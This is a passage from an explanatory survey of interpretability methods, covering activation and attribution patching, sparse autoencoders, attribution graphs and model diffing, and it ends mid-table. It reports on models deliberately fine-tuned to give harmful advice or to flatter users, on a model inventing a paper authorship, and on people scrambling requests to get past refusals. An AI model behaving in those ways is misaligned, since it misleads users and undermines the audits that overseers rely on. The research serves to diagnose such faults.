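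The logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look like a partial repair. In the bad run the model usually favours the wrong answer, and the damage may lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

### Choosing the matched prompt

A patch can only locate things that differ between the two prompts. The same sentence can therefore lead to different parts of the model, as in these pairs from Heimersheim and Nanda:

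| Pair of prompts | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | Where the model processes the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where it represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Where it settles which fact to recall |

Swapping activations within any of these pairs would miss a component that does the same thing for both prompts, however important it is. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with GPT-2 small, changing the repeated name in the sentence revealed at most one of the three heads known to copy the right name into the answer. Changing the names earlier in the sentence revealed all three with almost every variant of the method.

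If the two prompts are a user's original question and a paraphrase, they may differ in vocabulary, word order and length at once, and a successful patch could reflect any of these. It is better to look first for the smallest edit that still flips the answer, preferably one that keeps the number of tokens the same so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

The choice of comparison run can matter a lot. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They created the bad run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a landmark, rather than by using a second prompt. They then restored activations from the clean run. The effects were concentrated in the early-middle feed-forward layers, at the subject's last token.

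Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with 145 pairs of real prompts, swapping one subject for another. The peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. It was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together. Restoring several layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, tended to give a higher peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

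The likely reason is that noise is unlike anything in the model's training data and disrupts more than the fact in question. On the task with two names, GPT-2 small's name-copying heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names instead, the heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. On some arithmetic tasks, the swaps also gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend real prompts wherever possible, but they do not claim that the results obtained with noise are wrong.

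### Attribution patching

A full sweep over small components is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $a$ is an activation in the run to be patched, $a'$ is the stored activation from the other run and $M$ is the output score, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of the patch is

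$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^{\top}\,\nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast the score changes with each number in $a$. Multiplying it by the change the swap makes to $a$ gives the effect the swap would have if the rest of the network responded linearly. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all sites, so the whole sweep takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

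Networks do not respond linearly to changes in their activations, so the estimates can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice the measured size.

An overestimate is fairly harmless, because the investigator can actually patch the top candidates and discard those that fail, but a site with too low an estimate may never be tested. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of underestimates. One is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. The attention weight is then an S-shaped function of the underlying score, and the curve is almost flat at the starting point. If a patch moved the score from 8 to -2, the weight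 would fall from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the gradient at 8 predicts a fall of only 0.003. The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and when the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimate many times too small.

The improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the estimate, each time removing the gradient through a different layer.

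Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections close to the patched component miss most of the problem, because the largest errors come from the way later layers respond. When they corrected neurons using only the curvature of the neuron's own response, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction. Their method adds the next term of the approximation, calculated through the whole network:

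$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The size of the added term relative to $\hat{\Delta}$ also serves as a warning score. If the two are about equal, even the sign of the original estimate may be wrong. The correction needs one more backward pass for each component, so Zhang and Wang apply it only to components with a high warning score. A version that splits the swap into five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

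Taking the gradient halfway between the two activations also improves the estimates, because it cancels the error from simple curvature. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that these midpoint estimates came close to the true effect at the position where the model produces its answer.

The errors in attribution patching also follow a pattern that can be used to correct them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied a small example with GPT-2. Four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. They therefore measure a few components' effects exactly, by patching them, and use the errors in those estimates to adjust the others. On single prompts with Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26% less error than spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates.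 For effects averaged over many factual prompts in two other models, it removed 75 to 79% of the error in the uncorrected averages.

### Heads that name the task

Patching has produced a fairly detailed account of one common inconsistency, the sensitivity to wording described at the start of the first section. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a product's maker. Besides the fourfold difference on antonyms, they found that accuracy varied with wording in other tasks and models. Most of their detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

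Yang and colleagues compared two styles of prompt. An instruction-based prompt states the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is". An example-based prompt leaves the model to infer it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Earlier work had found that models use largely different heads to represent the task in the two styles, which might have explained the differences in accuracy. Yang's team looked for something the styles have in common.

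They decoded the output of every attention head with the logit lens and noticed that some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produce words that describe the task rather than the answer. On antonym prompts, for example, the output of head 22 in layer 13 decodes to "opposite" and "reverse". A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if its top ten decoded words include at least one from a prepared list, and for a whole prompt style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

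These thresholds are lenient, and the choice of words for the lists is partly subjective. Yang and colleagues had three commercial language models write alternative lists, and these lists gave comparable sets of heads. Even so, the words decoded from a head are often a mixture. One of the example heads for synonyms decodes to fragments of "equivalent" and several unrelated word fragments. The word lists help find candidate heads, but only an intervention can establish that a head matters.

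On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared in both styles, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. To test whether these heads have the same function in both, Yang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs into prompts like "Japan:", which contain no task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, rather than copying it from a single run, so that the average carried the task ("name the capital") but not a specific answer ("Tokyo"). They then multiplied the average by a scaling factor to strengthen it.

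The model then began to perform the task. Averages from instructions, from different wordings of the instruction, and from examples all had similar effects. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of these heads. The patches recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. For tasks near 10%, most of the information about what to do must reach the answer in some other way.

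### Why some wordings fail

If both styles use the same heads, a prompt's success may depend on how strongly it activates them. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more lexical task heads, and the heads' outputs were larger. Adding examples to a prompt, which usually improves accuracy, had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active lexical task heads.

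Yang and colleagues then tried to repair failures. For prompts that the model had answered wrongly, they replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers, and the share corrected depended on the task and the scaling.

They also examined a different set of heads further on in the model, which they call retrieval heads. These decode to possible answers, which for Japan might include "Tokyo" but also "kimonos". As the patch became stronger, more retrieval heads decoded to the correct answer, and they raised its logit further. This supports a two-step account in which the lexical task heads indicate what kind of fact the prompt asks for and the retrieval heads supply it. When the task signal is weak, the model can give a loosely associated answer. Asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car from a film, it sometimes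 answered with the film's title, "The Blues Brothers", instead of "Dodge".

The repairs are weaker evidence about the cause of the failures than they may seem, because a strong task signal could also help a prompt that had failed for some other reason. A more direct test would weaken the heads in a successful prompt to the level seen in a failed one and check whether the model makes the same mistake. The patches in the study only add task information.

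Some failures seem to involve a second task. One prompt gave the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and then asked about the Bluesmobile, and the model answered "America". The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. Prompts of this kind activated the heads for naming the maker less, and the heads for naming the country more, than prompts with clear examples did.

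The effect was extreme in a task where the model had to pick the even number from a list. The model was right 94% of the time with the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, but 0% of the time when the second example was changed to [4, 3] → 4. After that change, the even number came first in both examples, and the heads for "first" were more active.

The second result may not be a failure, because both rules fit the examples equally well and a person could reasonably pick the first number too. The missile prompt is a better case, since Apple is not a country and only "maker" fits both examples. Yang and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory. They compare activations but do not test whether silencing the competing heads would restore the intended answer.

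The study also doesn't explain why one wording activates the lexical task heads less than another with the same meaning. The cause must lie in earlier layers, where the model identifies the task from the prompt, and Yang and colleagues expect that stage to differ between instructions and examples. Function vectors, another representation of the task that earlier researchers extracted from example-based prompts, come from a largely separate set of heads. The logit lens would miss a representation of a task that has no simple name.

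### Open-ended answers

Patching suits these tasks because the right answer is only a word or two, so the investigator knows which token to measure and which wrong answer to compare it with. Many of the inconsistencies that worry developers appear in long answers, where neither is clear. One piece of medical advice may be safer than another without any single word accounting for the difference. An investigator could measure the logits at the first token where the good and bad answers diverge, but that difference may be uninformative, such as "The" instead of "It".

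Yang and colleagues tested longer outputs on 164 programming problems. They found heads that decode to "Python" and strengthened them while the model was completing JavaScript code. A small scaling factor changed nothing. A moderate one made the model switch to Python 90% of the time, although in one printed example it wrote the Python inside JavaScript comments. A large one made it repeat the word "Python" over and over. This shows that the heads can affect a long answer, but the test depends on a property that is easy to recognise.

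For harder properties, someone has to read the patched answers and grade them. Sampling also makes the answers vary, so each patch needs several answers, and a sweep over a thousand heads needs thousands of graded texts. The gradient shortcut doesn't work here, because a grade given to finished text has no gradient with respect to the activations.

A possible compromise is to score something inside the model instead of its text. Heimersheim and Nanda mention using the projection onto a probe. An investigator with a probe for deception, for instance, could patch earlier sites and see which ones raise or lower the probe's reading before the model has written anything. Attribution patching works too, because the reading is a single number with a gradient. However, the sites that affect the probe's reading may not be the ones that determine the answer.

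## Tracing one answer through sparse features

Suppose a model writes two long answers to the same prompt, and a reader marks one good and the other bad. The reader's grade has no gradient, but an investigator can use gradients of the probability the model assigned to each answer to estimate which parts of the model made the bad one more likely. This doesn't require choosing a single word to measure. The estimate only helps if a person can understand those parts, and neurons are often hard to understand.

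### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The idea that a model gives each concept a direction, because it has more concepts than neurons, is called the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where each $f_j$ is the direction for one concept, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and nearly all the amounts $a_j$ are zero at any one token.

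Three concepts can share two coordinates if their directions are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first coordinate is non-zero whenever any of the three is present, so it looks like a neuron with several meanings. Someone who knows the directions can still tell which concept is present if only one is present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from a large collection of activations. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

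$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ turns negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of one latent. Training adjusts both matrices to make

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

as small as possible on average. The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to reproduce. The second is a penalty on the latents' total activity, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active.

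Korznikov's team trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each dictionary had 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. Depending on the setting, an average of 80 to 320 latents were active at each token.

To label a latent, researchers usually look at the texts on which it is most active and the words that its direction promotes according to the logit lens. Often they give this material to another language model and ask for a short description. The labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which they had taken to represent any sum ending in 5 because of the text that followed it in the examples. They could check this by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such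 check exists for a latent labelled "deception".

### Latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use these latents to ask what made a bad completion likely. Their method starts from mean ablation. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, in a middle layer, and let $L$ be the log-loss of a completion, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The projection $p = a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how much of latent $i$'s direction the activation contains. Let $\bar{p} = \bar{a} \cdot d_i$ be the same projection for $\bar{a}$, the average activation over many prompts, and let $L(p)$ be the loss as a function of the projection. Replacing $p$ with $\bar{p}$ then changes the loss by

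$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L(\bar{p}) - L(p)$$

A positive value means the completion becomes less likely without the latent's contribution, so the latent supported it. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every latent, and OpenAI's dictionaries typically have two million latents.

The gradient gives an estimate instead. If $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$, the loss changes at the rate $g_t \cdot d_i$ as the projection onto $d_i$ grows. The ablation changes that projection by $(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i$. Multiplying the rate by the change gives

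$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} \approx (g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i\big) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

This is attribution patching with the average activation as the replacement and the log-loss as the score. One backward pass gives $g_t$ for every token in the prompt, and scoring each latent then takes only two dot products.

Now take a bad completion and a good one that the model sampled from the same prompt. They share the prompt's activations $a_t$, so only the gradients differ. If $g_t$ belongs to the bad completion and $g'_t$ to the good one, the difference in attribution is

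$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Suppose the activation exceeds the average by 3 along a latent's direction, and the gradients along that direction are -0.4 for the bad completion and -0.1 for the good one. The attributions are $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ and $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, a difference of 0.9. The latent made both completions more likely, but it raised the bad one's probability by a larger factor. By this estimate, returning the latent to its average would divide the bad completion's probability by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ and the good one's by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, so the odds of the bad completion against the good one would fall by a factor of about 2.5.

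Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over all the tokens of a prompt and then over many pairs of completions, which reduces the noise from particular wordings. They can do this because the same latents appear in every prompt.

A latent with a large gradient but an ordinary level of activity gets an attribution score close to zero. It could have produced the completion, but it wasn't unusually active in this case. Ranking latents by gradient alone therefore works well for finding steering directions, while attribution is better for diagnosis. For the same reason, the completions should be the model's own.

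The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the actual projection and the average one, as with the saturated attention in the previous section. The formula also leaves out the encoder and scores each latent's direction instead of its activity. Two million directions have to overlap in a space with far fewer dimensions, so a latent's score can probably include effects that come from other latents with similar directions.

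### The two case studies

The first test used the model OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. Many of the top latents decode to words like "outrage", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". For comparison, the researchers also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one, the method OpenAI had earlier used to find its "toxic persona" latent.

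Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with each latent in both lists and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. The attribution list contained more latents that could reduce misalignment in the bad model or produce it in the good one, and its average effect was also larger. They expect the gap between the lists to grow when fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once.

The second test used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of completions, attribution again did better than activation differences.

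Steering with the same latent produced the largest increase in both tests, raising misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The latent decodes to words such as "screaming" and "unacceptable", is most active on heated political commentary, and makes the model write aggressive, incendiary text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

The 53% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a grader would probably mark incendiary text as misaligned whatever caused the original fault. The evidence connecting the latent to the 35 bad completions is the attribution score, which is an approximation. The result for validation is more surprising, since agreeing with someone too readily is not obviously provocative. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not explain the overlap, but say it deserves more attention.

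Even if the latent is a real cause, the method doesn't show what in the prompt activated it or how it affected the words of the answer. To find out, an investigator has to follow the effects from one layer to the next.

### Attribution graphs

Latents from a sparse autoencoder are hard to trace through a network because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out, a latent typically combines extremely many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. They therefore explored transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input, but it uses many more units than the block does, and those units are rarely active. Researchers call these units features.

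Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and every later one. The imitation of the block's output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $l'$. Substituting these imitations for all the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model, which does roughly what the original does with units that people can more often interpret.

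A rough match to the original model is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so the method adds corrections for each prompt. It fixes the attention weights and some rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. At every layer and token, it also adds an error term equal to the difference between the feed-forward block's true output and the imitation. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

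An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Because the method has fixed everything nonlinear between features, a feature's total input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge is then 1.2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.5 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total is 2.0, and 15% of it comes from something nobody can interpret.

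The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the method prunes it. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and adding up all paths of any length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ now contains the scaled edges. $B$ gives each node's total influence on the output, and the method keeps the most influential nodes. The default setting removes about nine in ten nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then groups features with similar roles into "supernodes".

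The result is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in that model and running it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Dallas features activate Texas features, which help to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, and their results are on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

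### Unknown and half-familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's co-authors, the model said it could not do so with confidence. When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. If the model could not recall a real paper by either researcher, it should have declined both times.

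To find the mechanism, the researchers used a simpler question, which sport a person plays. The model declined to answer for Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. In the graph, this refusal traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant feed into this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activity further. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, a group of "known answer" features suppresses the "can't answer" group.

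Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with a word like "Hypothetical".

Several of the "known answer" features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though less so than in the Jordan prompt, and none were active in the Batson prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a misfire, in which a familiar name switches off the default refusal although the model knows nothing else about the person. The model then has to answer, so it makes a plausible guess.

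This account fits the evidence well, but the intervention does not single out wrong answers. Suppressing the same features also made the model hesitate about Jordan, whose sport it knows. The test therefore shows that the Karpathy answer depended on these features, but a correct answer would have given a similar result. Some other tests failed. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

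A graph of the Karpathy answer would also have been hard to interpret on its own. Attribution graphs contain only active features, but the important fact here is that the "can't answer" features were not active enough. To find the relevant features, the researchers compared prompts about known and unknown people and kept the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. As with patching, they needed a matched case in which the model behaved differently.

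### How much of an answer a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

Some of the loss happens in the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for their largest cross-layer transcoders:

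| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without the corrections for each prompt, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it left out any token that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. In one representative graph for the same model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly features, was 0.80.

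Attention causes a different kind of gap. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945, from three options. The graph shows that the answer came from the position of option B, but not how the model picked that option, because it did so through the attention weights, which the method takes as given. The graphs would probably also do badly at explaining failures that involve attention heads, like those in the previous section.

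Tracing also works less well on unusual inputs. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal. Auditors are likely to see many such inputs, because people trying to get around a model's safety training often disguise their requests.

A graph can also look complete and still describe the wrong mechanism. Because a cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, it can skip steps that the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes logical functions in several known steps. The transcoder gave the right outputs but represented the calculation as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. The evidence from real language models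 is preliminary and consists of cases where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

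The graphs are also slow to read. Anthropic reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Each graph explains only one token, so for an answer of several hundred tokens, an investigator has to guess which token is worth explaining.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping of features. They gave GPT-5 mini five texts for each feature, along with the words the feature promotes and suppresses, and asked for a description. The same model then sorted the described features into groups, at a cost of about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They compared these groups with ones people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. A language model read a group's description and tried to pick out which of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size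 and 67% for the human ones. The automatic and human groups scored equally on a second test, which used texts instead of features.

The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Doubling that group's activity raised the probability of the right capital, including on questions the model had answered wrongly. As with the heads that name the task, this is only weak evidence that a weak signal caused the failures.

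Open-ended searching was much less productive. Patel and colleagues had a model select the ten most promising of 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, and judged two of those ten to be interesting. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on attribution graphs for safety audits. Researchers can test a problem they find in a graph by intervening on the model. But finding no problem is only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a good chance the method missed the relevant computation.

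### Missing, split and absorbed features

Several of these limits come from defects in the dictionaries, which also affect latent attribution. A dictionary may have no latent for the concept that caused a bad answer. The concept's effect then appears in the reconstruction error or in the scores of latents with overlapping directions.

Larger dictionaries include more concepts but tend to split them into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features in larger dictionaries were narrower. If one cause is split among a dozen features, each gets a small attribution score, so none may reach the top of the list.

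Absorption is harder to notice. A specific feature can activate in place of a general one on some inputs, leaving a general feature that means something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". An investigator who sees that this feature is inactive on a sentence about New York might wrongly conclude that the model did not represent New York as a US city.

Grouping features by hand deals with some of the splitting, but it is slow and probably loses information. Smaller dictionaries split features less but capture less. Ameisen and colleagues are more hopeful about designs that learn general and specific features side by side, such as Matryoshka autoencoders.

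Korznikov and colleagues tested Matryoshka autoencoders and three other designs on artificial activations, each made of 100 numbers and built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, recovered 43%.

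Almost all the directions found were among the most common. This matters for tracing faults because a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million may well depend on something the model rarely represents.

In another experiment, Korznikov's team trained autoencoders on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. One version allowed each latent's direction to move only about 37 degrees from a random starting point. The partly random autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for targeted changes to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A convincing label or a successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a latent is one of the units the model uses.

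OpenAI's steering results partly withstand this objection. Dupre la Tour and Mossing measured how each direction changed the original model's behaviour and compared this with the usual effects of random latents. A direction can change behaviour reliably even if the dictionary divides the space badly. But the objection does cast doubt on the claim that "provocative" content is a single thing inside the model rather than a mixture of several.

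### Circuits made of neurons

The case for using dictionaries rests on the belief that neurons are unsuitable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of the feed-forward block, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. The team instead used the neurons' activations before the mixing and found circuits about a hundred times smaller. Their explanation is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons.

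They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". To judge a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit is enough to produce the full preference for the right verb.

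With a standard attribution method, neurons still did slightly worse than sparse autoencoder latents. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while the standard method used ten in their tests.

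They repeated the Dallas example and found 257 neurons with high attribution. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching the ones from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

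A small circuit can still be hard to read. This account doesn't cover the other 234 neurons, and one of the two in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They address this in a follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), which groups the neurons automatically and has Claude Opus 4.6 summarise each group. They apply the method to harmful medical advice as well as to state capitals.

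Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that cross-layer features were easier to interpret than neurons and left less of the computation unexplained. But they had selected neurons by how active they were, and Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the same tracing method on neurons chosen by attribution. The agreement task is also very simple, so we can't infer from a 200-neuron circuit for choosing a verb how many neurons it would take to explain a page of bad medical advice.

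Unlike sparse features, neurons leave no reconstruction error and need no separate training, so anyone with the weights of an open model can start investigating at once. Neurons also make it easier to follow a model through training. A dictionary learned from one version of the model may need further work before it suits the next, whereas the same neurons exist before and after fine-tuning, although what they do may have changed.

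## Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning

When a fault appears after an update, the previous version of the model is useful for comparison. Both versions can process the same text, and because fine-tuning starts from the old weights, a neuron or direction in one version usually has a counterpart in the other. Model diffing compares the two versions to find what training changed. It is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. In Anthropic's example, a programmer can then review 50 lines instead of a million. Networks are harder to compare than code because fine-tuning can change every weight slightly and the weights have no labels.

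### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts. If $h_j^{\text{base}}$ and $h_j^{\text{ft}}$ are the residual streams of the original and fine-tuned models at token $j$ in a middle layer, the difference is

$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{ft}} - h_j^{\text{base}}$$

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) calculated the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They then averaged the differences at each token position. Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular text and leaves what fine-tuning adds across all of them.

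They decoded the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, and Patchscope worked better. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt of words repeated in pairs, so the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the vector represents. They also used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model.

The tests covered 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods on them. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice and showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista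 and a quantum physicist with advice on high-growth stocks. Across the organisms, 20 to 80% of the top twenty Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

To test whether this helps an investigator who doesn't know what the fine-tuning taught, Minder's team gave GPT-5 the decoded words and steered texts. GPT-5 could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models before describing what the fine-tuning had taught. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required details.

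| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
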